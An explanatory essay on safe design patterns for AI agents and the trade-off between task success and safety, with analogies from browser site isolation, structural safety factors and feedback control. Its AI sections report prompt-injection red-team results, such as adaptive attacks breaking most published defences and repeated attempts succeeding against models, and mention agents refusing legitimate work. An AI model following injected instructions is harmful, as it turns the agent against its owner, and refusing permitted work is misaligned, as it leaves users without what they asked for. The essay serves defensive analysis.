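# Safe design patterns for AI systems and the trade-off between performance and safety

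## Modules, design patterns and the performance-safety frontier

A safe design pattern is a reusable way of arranging a system's parts to limit the harm a failure or an attack can cause. Engineers have used such patterns for decades in operating systems, banks and aircraft. Developers now apply them to AI systems, especially agents, which are AI models that choose actions, such as sending an email, editing a file or paying a bill, and carry them out through software tools. An agent with access to everything on its owner's computer can finish more work than one that can only read a calendar, but it can also do more harm when it makes a mistake or someone tricks it.

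Some design patterns for AI put a simple safety component beside a complex model. Others separate untrusted text from the ability to take actions, replace one general system with several narrow ones, or leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. All of them restrict some part of the system, so they can reduce performance, the share of the intended work that the system completes. Judging whether a restriction is worth the lost performance requires some vocabulary from software engineering and a little mathematics from the study of trade-offs.

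### Modules, interfaces and patterns

A module is a part of a system that does a defined job and interacts with the other parts only through an interface, the set of requests it accepts and answers it returns. For example, an online shop's payment module accepts an order number and an amount from the rest of the shop, collects the card number directly from the customer, and returns "paid" or "declined". No other part of the shop handles card numbers, so an attacker who breaks into the review pages finds none there.

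Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, treated a module as an assignment of responsibility and argued that its interface should reveal as little as possible about its inner workings. He compared two ways of dividing up a small indexing program. The conventional design made each processing step a module, so a change in how the program stored its lines of text required changes in every module. In his alternative, only one module depended on the storage format, so only that module had to change. Parnas wanted to make programs easier to change and understand and did not address safety, but a boundary that confines a change will often confine a fault too. He also noted that, with the usual programming methods, his alternative would in most cases run less efficiently because control passes between the modules so often.

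A constrained component is a module with deliberate limits on what it can read, change or trigger. The shop's payment module, for example, might only be able to charge a card for the amount of an open order, so it could not issue refunds or read home addresses. If the module has a programming error, the damage is limited to wrong charges on open orders.

Airlines and charities isolate card handling in much the same way. Engineers call a general solution like this to a recurring problem a design pattern, and they write it down so that others can reuse it. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Design Patterns*, an online catalogue, lists 45 of them for AI systems. For example, "bulkhead isolation" keeps a failure in one partition from spreading to the next, and "checkpoint-rollback" returns a system to an earlier state known to be good. Each entry describes the problem, the structure and the consequences,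 including drawbacks and risks as well as benefits.

### The principles behind the patterns

Most of these patterns apply principles much older than modern AI. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, and offered eight principles for making the flaws fewer and less serious. Three of them matter most for AI design.

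Least privilege means giving every program and user only the permissions the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's example was the military rule of "need to know", under which people see only the secrets their work requires. Earlier in the paper, they use an airline to show why users need different levels of authority, and that example fits the principle too. A reservation clerk can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for certain flights. The airline may withhold the list from the clerk so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. Similarly, an AI agent that summarises a mailbox needs permission to read messages but not to send them.

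Separation of duties splits a sensitive action between two parties. Saltzer and Schroeder called it separation of privilege and compared it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which opens only with two keys. When different people, programs or organisations hold the keys, a single accident or deception is not enough to trigger the action. In the online shop, one employee might request a large refund and another approve it.

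Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses anything nobody has expressly allowed. This makes design mistakes easier to notice. If a designer leaves a legitimate action off a list of permitted actions, the system refuses it and a user soon complains. With a list of forbidden actions, the system allows any dangerous action the designer forgot to include, and people may never notice the gap in normal use.

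Two more principles come from general safety engineering. The first, redundancy, duplicates a part or function so that the system survives a failure. If any one of three pumps is enough, and each fails independently one day in a hundred, all three fail together only one day in a million. This calculation doesn't hold if all three are plugged into the same socket, because their failures are no longer independent. One remedy is the second principle, diversity, which means using different kinds of parts for the same job. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to ordinary cameras.

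Defence in depth places different safeguards in sequence, so that an attack or error has to get past all of them. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that AI developers were adopting this strategy, with safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. As with pumps, the protection depends on whether the layers fail independently. The Delegation Risk Framework's catalogue gives an illustration in which three layers each stop 90% of failures. Together they would stop 99.9% if they were independent, but might stop only 95% if they shared blind spots, which would let through fifty times as many failures. One easily checked warning sign in the catalogue is that several checking layers all run on the same provider's language model.

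Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles were most useful as warnings rather than absolute rules. One reason to treat them this way is that following them has drawbacks. Requiring two keys takes up two people's time. Refusing access by default blocks some legitimate requests that nobody thought to list. Another of the eight principles requires checking every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism towards designers who want to gain speed by reusing the result of an earlier check.

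### Domination and the frontier

Comparing designs requires at least two numbers, one for performance and one for safety. Researchers usually measure performance by the task success rate, which some papers call utility. The safety measure is the violation rate, the share of trials in which the system does something it must not do. When the trials are deliberate attacks, researchers call this the attack success rate. A common attack on agents is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material an AI model reads, such as a web page or an email, to change what the model does.

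Each design x has a task success S(x) and a violation rate V(x). Design x dominates design y if S(x) ≥ S(y) and V(x) ≤ V(y), with at least one inequality strict. The performance-safety frontier is the set of available designs that no other available design dominates. Mathematicians call such a set a Pareto front, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, though Emmerich and Deutz (2018) note in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* that Francis Edgeworth had the idea earlier. The frontier is useful because identifying it requires no opinion about how much safety is worth, so two people who disagree on that question should still agree to discard every dominated design.

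Suppose a company has four versions of an office agent. The figures are invented.

| Design | Task success | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| A: acts freely | 95% | 10% |
| B: a checker reviews outgoing actions | 90% | 4% |
| C: a cruder checker does the same | 85% | 6% |
| D: may only use a short list of approved actions | 70% | 1% |

B dominates C because it completes more tasks with fewer violations. A, B and D form the frontier. Dominated systems sometimes stay in use, often because an organisation installed them years ago or because nobody compared them with the alternatives.

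B also dominates an even mixture of A and D. If the company sent a random half of its tasks to A and the other half to D, the average success rate would be 82.5% and the average violation rate 5.5%. Any random mixture of A and D lies on the straight line between their two points, and B lies on the better side of that line.

The trade-off between task success and safety also changes along the frontier. Moving from A to B lowers task success by 5 points and violations by 6 points, a loss of about 0.8 points of success for each point of safety gained. Moving from B to D lowers success by 20 points and violations by 3, a loss of about 6.7 points for each point of safety, or eight times as much. A claim that safety requires giving up little performance, or a lot, may therefore be true of one stretch of a frontier and false of the next. The success a company gives up by using the safer of two systems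 is part of its safety tax, and a company whose rivals all run A may be reluctant to accept it.

### Weights and fixed limits

The frontier rules out C but does not determine which of A, B and D is best. Choosing among them requires a preference between performance and safety, and there are two standard ways to state it.

The first is to give violations a weight λ and pick the design with the highest value of S − λV. The weight is the number of points of success that the chooser would give up to avoid one point of violations. A beats B when 0.95 − 0.10λ > 0.90 − 0.04λ, which means λ < 5/6. B beats D when 0.90 − 0.04λ > 0.70 − 0.01λ, which means λ < 20/3. The rule therefore selects A for weights below 5/6, B for weights between 5/6 and 20/3, and D for weights above 20/3, and it does not select C at any weight.

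A familiar way to set the weight λ is to express both goals in money. If a completed task earns 10 euros and a violation costs 50, λ is 5 and the company should run B. If a violation costs 100 euros, λ is 10 and it should run D. Some violations, such as leaking a medical record, have no set price. Jakob and Blume (2014), in *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum*, point out that expressing everything in costs is still a weighted sum, and that the conversion often distorts the original goals.

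The other way is to set a maximum violation rate and choose the most successful design that stays within it. A limit of 5% selects B. A limit of 3% selects D, even though B exceeds the limit by only one percentage point and completes 20 percentage points more of the work. A limit of 0.5% rules out every design, so a new one would be needed, whereas a weighted sum always ranks some design first, however dangerous they all are.

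Weights can also miss designs on the frontier that limits can select. A design E with 78% success and a 3% violation rate would belong on the frontier, because no single design dominates it. But E scores higher than B only when λ is above 12, and higher than D only when λ is below 4, so no weight selects it, whereas a 3% limit on violations does. Jakob and Blume call this failure of the weighted sum a serious drawback; it occurs wherever the frontier bends inward. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on structural design, includes a theorem that every design on the frontier is the best available under some choice of limits. Missing E may matter little if a company can assign tasks at random, because it could give two thirds of them to B and one third to D and reach 83.3% success at the same 3% violation rate. It matters more if the company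 must use one design for every task.

Jakob and Blume also argue that experts usually find it easier to name an acceptable level of something they measure every day than an abstract weight. Safety engineers tend to work with limits. The National Academies report describes tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context, and the engineer's task as designing a system whose risk falls below it. Setting that level takes a discussion among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. The level also depends on the use, so the same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in commercial service than in military service.

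A company can state either preference before or after it sees the designs. Emmerich and Deutz distinguish between stating it first, which makes the search an ordinary optimization for one best design, and working out the frontier first, then choosing with the trade-offs in view. A company that chooses afterwards may learn that it can have B by giving up 5 points. It may also be tempted to relax a limit once it sees what it must give up to keep that limit.

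### Moving along a frontier and shifting it

Many safety measures have an adjustable setting. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes an agent safeguard with an adjustable budget for the steps it lets through. With all four language models in the experiment, raising the budget let more harmless steps through and made the agents more useful, but it also let through more high-risk steps. Adjusting such a setting moves a system along its performance-safety frontier without shifting the frontier itself.

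Tuning alone cannot always improve both performance and safety. Suppose an agent receives a request to forward a file, which could come from its owner's manager or from an attacker, and everything the agent can observe is identical in both cases. If it forwards the file with probability p, it obeys the attacker with probability p and wrongly refuses the manager with probability 1 − p. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) proves that these two error rates add up to exactly 1 under any policy, so at least one of them is a half or more. The agent can lower the total only with extra information that distinguishes the two cases, such as a digital signature or a phone call to the manager. The theorem does not establish how often such indistinguishable pairs arise in ordinary work. If they are rare, the trade-off can be unavoidable but small.

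The frontier shifts outward when a new design achieves more success at the same violation rate, or fewer violations at the same level of success. In an early example, Parnas proposed tools that would let programmers write strictly separate modules and then merge them into efficient code, keeping the benefits of separation without losing speed. For AI systems, the Delegation Risk Framework's *Capability-Trust Tradeoff* lists better verification, architecture and monitoring as ways to shift the frontier. It also lists restrictions on capability, which is questionable because, by its own description, these "trade raw capability for trust". Such a trade moves a system along the frontier unless the removed capability was of no use to anyone.

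Confusing the two kinds of movement can make the trade-off seem to disappear. *AgentCanary* (2026) tested a range of models as agents and found that safety and usefulness aligned, with no model achieving high safety by refusing so much that it became useless. But it compared different models, and a better-built model can easily be ahead on both measures. The comparison doesn't show what happens to a given model when its owner tightens the restrictions.

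*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) goes further and disputes that the frontier slopes downward for agents in business. It argues that companies will not connect an agent to their core records if they cannot control it, so a control that rules out known failures increases the work agents do. It also cites a defence against prompt injection under which task completion was 77%, compared with 84% without it. Most of the argument depends on measuring performance by work done in deployment instead of success in a test. By that measure, design A might score close to zero, because nobody would switch it on. The paper concedes that a policy which refers too many decisions to humans will make an agent less useful, so the trade-off returns once the controls are strict enough.

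### Why a measured frontier can mislead

The points in the table above are invented, and points measured in real tests would have errors. If the company ran B and C on 100 trials each, the standard error of the difference between their violation rates would be about 3 percentage points, which is larger than the 2-point difference it hoped to detect. With 1,000 trials each, the standard error would be just under 1 percentage point. In small tests, one design may therefore appear to dominate another by chance.

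A violation rate also treats all violations alike. The National Academies report defines risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, but a violation rate measures only frequency. Of 40 violations in 1,000 trials of design B, 39 might be calendar invitations sent to the wrong colleague and one the deletion of a customer database. Another design with 60 violations, all of them misdirected invitations, would look worse in the table but be much safer. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, lowering a second setting, the threshold that singles out the riskiest cases, made agents more useful by giving too little weight to rare, high-risk cases.

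Rare harms are also the hardest to count. A design with a true violation rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of committing no violations in n independent trials. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 trials this rate is 0.3%, so a system that commits violations at that rate would still pass all 1,000 about one time in twenty. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 warning by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, written for medicine, that observing zero events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. A company would need about 3,000 trials without a violation to support a claim that its system meets a 0.1% limit.

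Whether 0.3% is small depends on how much the system is used, since at a million uses it means 3,000 violations. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to estimate expected failures, and finds that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by orders of magnitude in expected failures.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that prompt injections against browser agents running Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios are treated as independent trials, this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. It is good evidence against a rate of 10% but weak evidence against 1%.

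The assumption of independence is also doubtful. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat's account of the test results that Anthropic published in February 2026. In a setting where the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have had about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The most likely explanation is that attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. Two hundred attempts on one scenario therefore provide much less information than one attempt on each of 200 scenarios. A violation rate also means little unless the setting and the number of attempts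 are reported with it.

Unlike accidents, attackers adapt to a system's design. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. A frontier drawn from the original figures would have overstated the safety of most of these defences by almost the full length of the axis. The International AI Safety Report's 2025 update likewise found that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time, even though success rates for prompt injection were falling.

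*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of how researchers validate agents, warns that testing for deliberate attacks does not cover accidental failures, or vice versa. Of the 61 safety papers it classified, 23 addressed accidental failures, 29 addressed attacks and only 9 addressed both. Papers on accidents and papers on attacks use different methods and standards, and a single "violation rate" may refer to either kind of failure with no indication of which.

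Safety tests can still detect some harms reliably, as Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. For a harm that occurs in 1% of trials, 299 independent prompts keep the chance of a falsely clean result below 5%, and common public benchmarks are larger than that. Tests reveal much less about very rare harms. Once a harm rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials shift the odds between that rate and half of it by less than a factor of two.

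Kaur's solution is a test that better distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones. If a team of testers breaks 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt by that team multiplies the odds that a system is safe by nine. That is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark would provide for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. A team that breaks 90% of both kinds has the same attack success rate on unsafe systems, but its failure to break a particular system is no evidence that the system is safe.

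## What separation and safety margins cost in other engineering fields

Engineers in older fields also give up performance for safety or separation, and they can often measure the loss more easily than AI developers can. Aircraft engineers can weigh a part, and a browser company can time page loads on millions of computers. The table lists four trade-offs that engineers have analysed, each by a different method.

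| Field | Quantity gained | Quantity lost | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product architecture | Freedom to change or replace parts separately | Weight, space and energy | Taking products apart and counting connections |
| Web browsers | Separation of one website's data from another's | Memory and loading time | Comparing two groups of users |
| Structures | A lower chance of collapse | Weight and material | Calculation from load and strength |
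| Feedback control | Smaller disturbances at some frequencies | Larger disturbances at others | Mathematical proof |

### Why a laptop is less modular than a desktop

Manufacturers usually want modules for commercial reasons, such as using the same motor in three products, having separate teams design separate parts, or selling replacement batteries. In *Tradeoff between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products*, Hölttä, Suh and de Weck (2005) asked why modularity had still made so little progress in cars, aircraft and portable electronics. They hypothesized that tight limits on mass, volume and power push designers towards integral architectures, in which one part serves several functions and the parts depend closely on one another.

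The suspected cause is the interface. A removable battery needs its own casing, a connector and a latch, while a sealed battery can rely on the phone's shell. Conventional airliners also separate functions, with wings for lift, a fuselage for passengers and a tail for control. Boeing's blended-wing-body concept merges all three into one shape. Boeing projected that it would weigh 18% less at take-off and burn 32% less fuel per seat than a conventional design for about 480 passengers.

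Testing the hypothesis required measuring modularity. Engineers start with a design structure matrix, a table with one row and one column for each component. A 1 means two components connect, physically or by passing power or information, and a 0 means they do not. Here is the matrix for a hypothetical device in which the battery connects to the circuit board, the board to the screen, and the screen to a glass cover.

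| | Battery | Board | Screen | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Board | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Screen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cover | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*Degree of modularity in engineering systems and products* (Hölttä-Otto and de Weck, 2007) uses two measures of such a matrix. One is the non-zero fraction, which is the number of 1s divided by the number of places where a 1 could appear. Four components give 4 × 3 = 12 places off the diagonal, and six of those places hold a 1, so the fraction is 0.5. It would be 1 if every component touched every other.

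Now suppose the cover attaches to the board instead of the screen. The matrix still has six 1s and the fraction is still 0.5, but a change to the board can now affect every other part. The second measure, the singular value modularity index, reflects this difference in arrangement. Mathematicians can break any matrix into a sum of simple patterns, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_N give the strength of each pattern. The values drop sharply when a few highly connected components account for most of the structure, and gradually when the connections are spread out. The 2005 version of the index is

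SMI = 1 − (1 / Nσ₁) × Σ σᵢ(σᵢ − σᵢ₊₁), summed from i = 1 to N − 1.

A higher index means a more modular product. The original chain of four parts has singular values of 1.62, 1.62, 0.62 and 0.62. The only drop, from 1.62 to 0.62, contributes 1.62 × 1.00. Dividing that by 4 × 1.62 gives 0.25, and subtracting the result from 1 gives an index of 0.75. The version with the board as a hub has singular values of 1.73, 1.73, 0 and 0, and its index is 0.57. If all four parts touch one another, the index is 0.50.

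The formula gives a product in which every part is connected to every other a score of 2/N, which is 0.50 with four parts but 0.29 with seven, so scores for products with different numbers of parts are not strictly comparable. The 2007 version instead fits a curve to the decline of the singular values.

Hölttä and colleagues took apart two pairs of products with similar functions: a 1996 desk phone and a 1998 mobile phone, and a desktop computer and a laptop from around 2000. They chose an old mobile phone because it had no functions that the desk phone lacked. Besides the index, they counted functions per component, a number that should be higher in an integral product. They also applied an earlier measure that compares the connections inside modules with those between modules.

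| Product | SMI | Functions per component | Connections inside versus between modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk phone | 0.87 | 4.07 | 0.59 |
| Mobile phone | 0.78 | 4.64 | 0.57 |
| Desktop computer | 0.87 | 4.43 | 0.68 |
| Laptop | 0.83 | 6.00 | 0.55 |

The portable product is less modular on all three measures, but the gap between the phones on the last measure is tiny, and that measure depends on where the analyst draws the module boundaries. The portable products also had fewer connections in total, but each had one part that connected to almost everything else (the motherboard in the laptop and the upper case in the mobile phone). They were therefore more like the hub in the example above than a product in which every part connects to every other.

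Two pairs of products are limited evidence, although *Metrics for Assessing Coupling Density and Modularity in Complex Products and Systems* applied the two 2007 measures to 15 products and found that the index ranged from about 0.05 to 0.95. A more basic limitation is that the 2005 comparison did not measure performance, for example by building a more modular laptop and weighing it. The study therefore supports the direction of the trade-off but does not estimate its size, such as the grams added per module boundary.

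Modularity probably reduces performance much more in some technologies than in others. Hölttä and colleagues cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argued that modularity carries a large penalty in high-power mechanical products, where the interfaces themselves take up space and add weight, and a much smaller one in low-power signal processors. A steel shaft carries loads and rotates at the same time, and designers cannot easily assign those functions to separate parts. Computer chips come much closer to full modularity.

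Sinha, Suh and de Weck (2018) argue in *Integrative Complexity* that dividing a system into modules redistributes its complexity but does not necessarily reduce it. They subtract the complexity scores of the separate modules from the score of the whole system and call the remainder integrative complexity. Someone still has to manage this remainder, however well each module works alone. Suppose the four-part device consists of two modules, battery with board and screen with cover, and all connections are equally complex. By their formula, about 40% of the complexity due to connections lies between the modules in the chain version, and about 62% in the hub version.

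### The cost of separating websites in Chrome

Keeping software modules apart takes memory and time. Google's Chrome browser provides unusually good measurements of both. A web page often contains frames from other websites, such as advertisements or payment forms. Chrome used to run many of these frames in one process, a running program with its own area of memory. Chrome's Site Isolation feature, which reached all desktop users in 2018, gives each website its own process.

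*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes a browser design that defends against two kinds of attacker. One uses a bug in the code that draws web pages to take over the process running it. The other uses hardware attacks such as Spectre, which exploit the way processors run some instructions early, on a guess. When the guess is wrong, the discarded work leaves traces that can reveal the contents of memory. Spectre requires no bug in the browser, so Google could not eliminate it by fixing browser bugs. Site Isolation assumes that an attacker can read everything in its own process, and keeps other websites' data out of that process. The central browser process records which site each page-drawing process belongs to, and refuses that process's requests for another site's cookies or saved passwords.

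Site Isolation leaves some gaps. Images and scripts from other sites still enter a page's process, because the web allows pages to include them, and different subdomains of one site can share a process. The operating system and hardware must still stop attacks that cross from one process to another. The protection is nevertheless substantial. Reis and colleagues found 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that let one site read another's content, a class of bug that Site Isolation blocks by design. Outsiders reported nine such bugs in the six months before the launch and two in the six months after. These counts are small, and bug hunters may have moved on to other targets.

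Reis and colleagues measured the effects of Site Isolation by comparing equal-sized groups of Windows users with and without it for two weeks in October 2018. The median number of page-drawing processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each process was smaller, so total memory use rose by only 9–13%. The time before a page showed its first content rose by at most 2.25%, from 457 to 467 milliseconds among the faster page loads. When users pressed the back or forward button, it rose by 28%, from 177 to 227 milliseconds, because a page stored on the computer loads too quickly to hide the time needed to start a new process.

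Chrome's engineers put much of their effort into reducing the overhead in load time and memory. Chrome starts a new process while it waits for the network, and it keeps a spare process ready. Without the spare, page loads would have slowed by 5.1% instead of 2.25%. Tabs showing the same site can share a process, which saves memory for people who keep many tabs open. In a laboratory test with a single tab, one page that needed ten processes used 89% more memory, so benchmarking one page at a time would have greatly overstated the overhead for most users. Developing the design took about five years and 450,000 lines of new or altered code.

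Site Isolation also made some other defences unnecessary. Browser makers had tried to stop Spectre by changing how they compile JavaScript, which slowed some programs by up to 15% and still missed some variants. They had also made the browser's clocks less precise and switched off a memory-sharing feature that some web applications needed. Chrome reversed these measures where Site Isolation was on, and recovered the speed and the features. Site Isolation comes close to dominating the compiler changes on the performance-safety frontier, but it uses more memory, and the compiler changes also stopped some attacks across process boundaries.

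Phones have less memory, and their operating systems close background pages early, which leaves fewer opportunities to share processes. Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019) therefore announced a partial version for Android that covers sites where users enter passwords. Chromium's *Site Isolation* page reports that this version uses 3–5% more memory and runs only on phones with at least 2 gigabytes. Google (2021) still considered isolating every site "too costly for most Android devices", but added sites where people log in through another company's account and sites that request isolation through an HTTP header.

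This selection uses logging in as a sign that a site holds valuable data. According to Chromium's *Process model and site isolation*, the remaining sites share processes and can generally read one another's data. Google switched off the compiler defences on Android at the same time because they were slower and less effective than isolation. The sites that were not selected therefore lost those defences and did not get isolation.

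Google acknowledges that no single default can suit billions of Chrome users with different risks. Its *Advancing Protection in Chrome on Android* describes a stricter setting for journalists, elected officials and others at high risk, which isolates all sites on phones with at least 4 gigabytes of memory. The setting also turns off the compilers that make JavaScript fast, which slows some websites but would have blocked about half of the known exploited bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

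The overhead that ruled out full isolation in 2021 may also be temporary. In January 2026, Firefox, a competing browser, brought its desktop Site Isolation safeguards to Android (Firefox, 2026). Its release notes give no figure for memory use.

### Strength against weight

Structural engineers usually make a structure safer by using more material. The factor of safety is the load at which the structure fails divided by the load it has to carry. The idea goes back at least to the French engineer Bernard Forest de Bélidor in 1729.

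Suppose a steel rod must hold 100 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes. The steel begins to stretch permanently at 250 newtons per square millimetre, so a rod with a cross-section of 400 square millimetres is just strong enough. That rod weighs 3.1 kilograms per metre. A factor of safety of 2 requires 800 square millimetres, which raises the weight to 6.3 kilograms per metre. For a rod hanging from a ceiling, doubling the factor doubles the weight and has little other effect.

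The weight added by a safety factor grows faster in anything that has to lift its own structure. Suppose an aircraft carries a load of 1,000 kilograms and needs 0.2n kilograms of structure per kilogram of total weight, where n is the safety factor. Its total weight is then 1,000 / (1 − 0.2n). The figures are invented, but the way the weight grows with n is realistic.

| Factor of safety | Structure (kg) | Total weight (kg) |
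|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 429 | 1,429 |
| 2 | 667 | 1,667 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 | No solution | No solution |

Raising the safety factor from 1.5 to 2 adds 238 kilograms of structure, and raising it from 3 to 4 adds 2,500 kilograms. At a factor of 5, the structure can carry only its own weight. This is why aircraft designers commonly use a factor of about 1.5, while typical values are 2 for the structural members of a building and 3.5 to 4 for pressure vessels. Aircraft makers compensate for the thin margin with strict quality control and maintenance. When even the standard factor would make a part too heavy, they sometimes accept a lower one and do additional analysis and inspection to compensate.

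A fixed factor ignores how much the load and the strength vary. Reliability-based design replaces it with a target probability of failure. In the simplest version, load and strength are independent and each follows a normal distribution, with means μ_L and μ_R and standard deviations σ_L and σ_R. The engineer calculates the reliability index

β = (μ_R − μ_L) / √(σ_R² + σ_L²)

and the probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The index counts how many standard deviations separate the average margin from zero.

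Two hypothetical rods each have an average strength of 150 kilonewtons and an average load of 100, so both have a factor of safety of 1.5. For the first rod, load and strength each have a standard deviation of 10, which gives a reliability index of 3.54 and a failure probability of about 1 in 5,000. For the second, both standard deviations are 20, which gives an index of 1.77 and a failure probability of about 1 in 26. The second rod is about 190 times as likely to fail, even though its factor of safety is the same.

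An engineer who instead sets a target of 1 in 10,000 needs an index of 3.72. If the standard deviations stay the same, the well-understood rod needs an average strength of 153 kilonewtons and the other rod needs 205, so it is about a third heavier. The extra weight is needed because of the greater uncertainty. Better steel-making or better measurement of the loads can reduce that weight without raising the risk.

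Most engineers never do this calculation for an individual building. The committees that write building codes do it for typical cases and turn the results into a separate factor for each type of load. American codes, for example, commonly multiply the weight of the building by 1.2 and the weight of people and furniture by 1.6, because the building's weight is easier to predict. The European standard EN 1990 sets a target reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, which corresponds to about 7 failures in 100,000.

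These probabilities are only as accurate as the assumptions behind them. An engineer who assumed standard deviations of 10 when the true values were 20 would underestimate the risk 190-fold, as the two rods show. The calculation also leaves out events that nobody has assigned a probability, such as an error in the drawings. A generous fixed factor gives some protection against those too, which is one reason to keep minimum margins even where good statistics exist.

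### The Bode integral

Better steel or better data can make a structural margin cheaper, but feedback control contains a trade-off that no improvement in the controller can remove. A feedback controller measures what a system is doing and corrects it, as an autopilot does when a gust tips an aircraft. Engineers describe its performance with the sensitivity function S, which compares the effect of a disturbance with and without feedback. The controller halves disturbances at frequencies where |S| is 0.5 and doubles them where |S| is 2.

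Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found in the 1940s that these values cannot all be small, and later researchers extended the result to unstable systems. In its general form, the Bode sensitivity integral is

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pₖ).

Here ω is frequency in radians per second, and one cycle per second is about 6.3 radians per second. The pₖ are the unstable poles of the system inside the loop, which describe how fast its output would grow without control. For a stable system, the right-hand side is zero. The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the controller suppresses disturbances, so it must be positive at other frequencies.

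If a controller halves all disturbances at frequencies up to 10 radians per second, this contributes −10 × ln 2, or about −6.9, to the integral. The controller must then amplify disturbances at other frequencies to balance it, for example by doubling them over the next 10 radians per second or increasing them by 19% over the next 40. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

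The theorem requires a linear system, in which doubling an input doubles the response, and the system's behaviour must not change over time. The loop must be stable with the controller running, and the combined response of controller and system must weaken at high frequencies at least as fast as 1/ω². An idealised loop that weakens only as 1/ω can suppress disturbances at every frequency, but real sensors and motors add delays of their own, so physical loops normally meet the 1/ω² condition.

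In his 1989 lecture "Respect the Unstable", published in 2003, Honeywell control engineer Gunter Stein explained why the integral matters in practice. He compared the designer to someone with a shovel, who can move dirt from one frequency to another but never get rid of any. An unstable system starts with a pile of dirt, because the right-hand side of the equation is positive before the controller suppresses anything.

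One of Stein's examples was the X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings. Its designers accepted an unstable airframe in exchange for better manoeuvrability and lower drag. In a simplified model, the unstable pole is at about 6 radians per second, so without control a small deviation would double in about 0.12 seconds. The control system can act effectively only up to about 40 radians per second, because its actuators, sensors and computers have limits and the airframe flexes.

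These two numbers determine how well any linear controller can perform. Almost all of the integral must fit below 40 radians per second, so the average of ln|S| over that range is about 6π/40, or 0.47. Even a controller that spreads the amplification evenly has |S| = e^0.47, or about 1.6, throughout the range. If it must also halve disturbances below 5 radians per second, the amplification over the rest of the range rises to about 1.9.

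A high peak also leaves less room for error. On a Nyquist plot, which engineers use to check stability, the loop's distance from instability is 1 divided by the peak of |S|. With |S| held evenly at 1.6, the phase margin, a standard measure of how much unexpected delay the loop can tolerate, is about 36 degrees. Aerospace engineers usually ask for 45 degrees. Tuning could not have closed that gap with the same airframe and hardware.

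Stein warned more broadly that an unstable system depends on its controller at every moment, and that the controller works only within limits. An aircraft's control surfaces, for example, can move only so far and so fast. Once a disturbance exceeds what they can counteract, the aircraft goes out of control, just as it would without a controller. Stein illustrated the danger with the 1989 crash of a Swedish Gripen fighter prototype and the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident.

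### Proved limits and reducible costs

The Bode integral is the only proved limit among the trade-offs described here, and although it fixes a total, how much harm that total does depends on the design. If the X-29's usable range had extended to 80 radians per second instead of 40, the same total would have required an amplification of only 1.27. A sensor that detected gusts ahead of the aircraft would also help, because it would let the controller act before feedback could, and the integral does not limit that kind of correction. Making the airframe stable would remove the positive term altogether, but the aircraft would lose the manoeuvrability that the designers wanted.

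The costs of the other three methods depend on the state of the technology. Chrome's developers cut the delay from Site Isolation by more than half by using a spare process. Better quality control allows a lighter structure at the same probability of failure. Hölttä and colleagues observed a pattern in four products, but their work doesn't rule out a laptop that is both lighter and more modular than the one they took apart. Still, these costs may never fall to zero. An additional process will always need some memory, and a stronger rod of the same steel and length will always weigh more.

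Neither Hölttä and colleagues nor Stein drew any comparison with AI. The Bode integral does not apply to a language model, because a language model is not a linear system with a sensitivity function. The most similar result in AI is the proof about requests that an agent cannot tell apart from attacks. There, too, a designer can only redistribute a fixed total of errors unless the conditions change.

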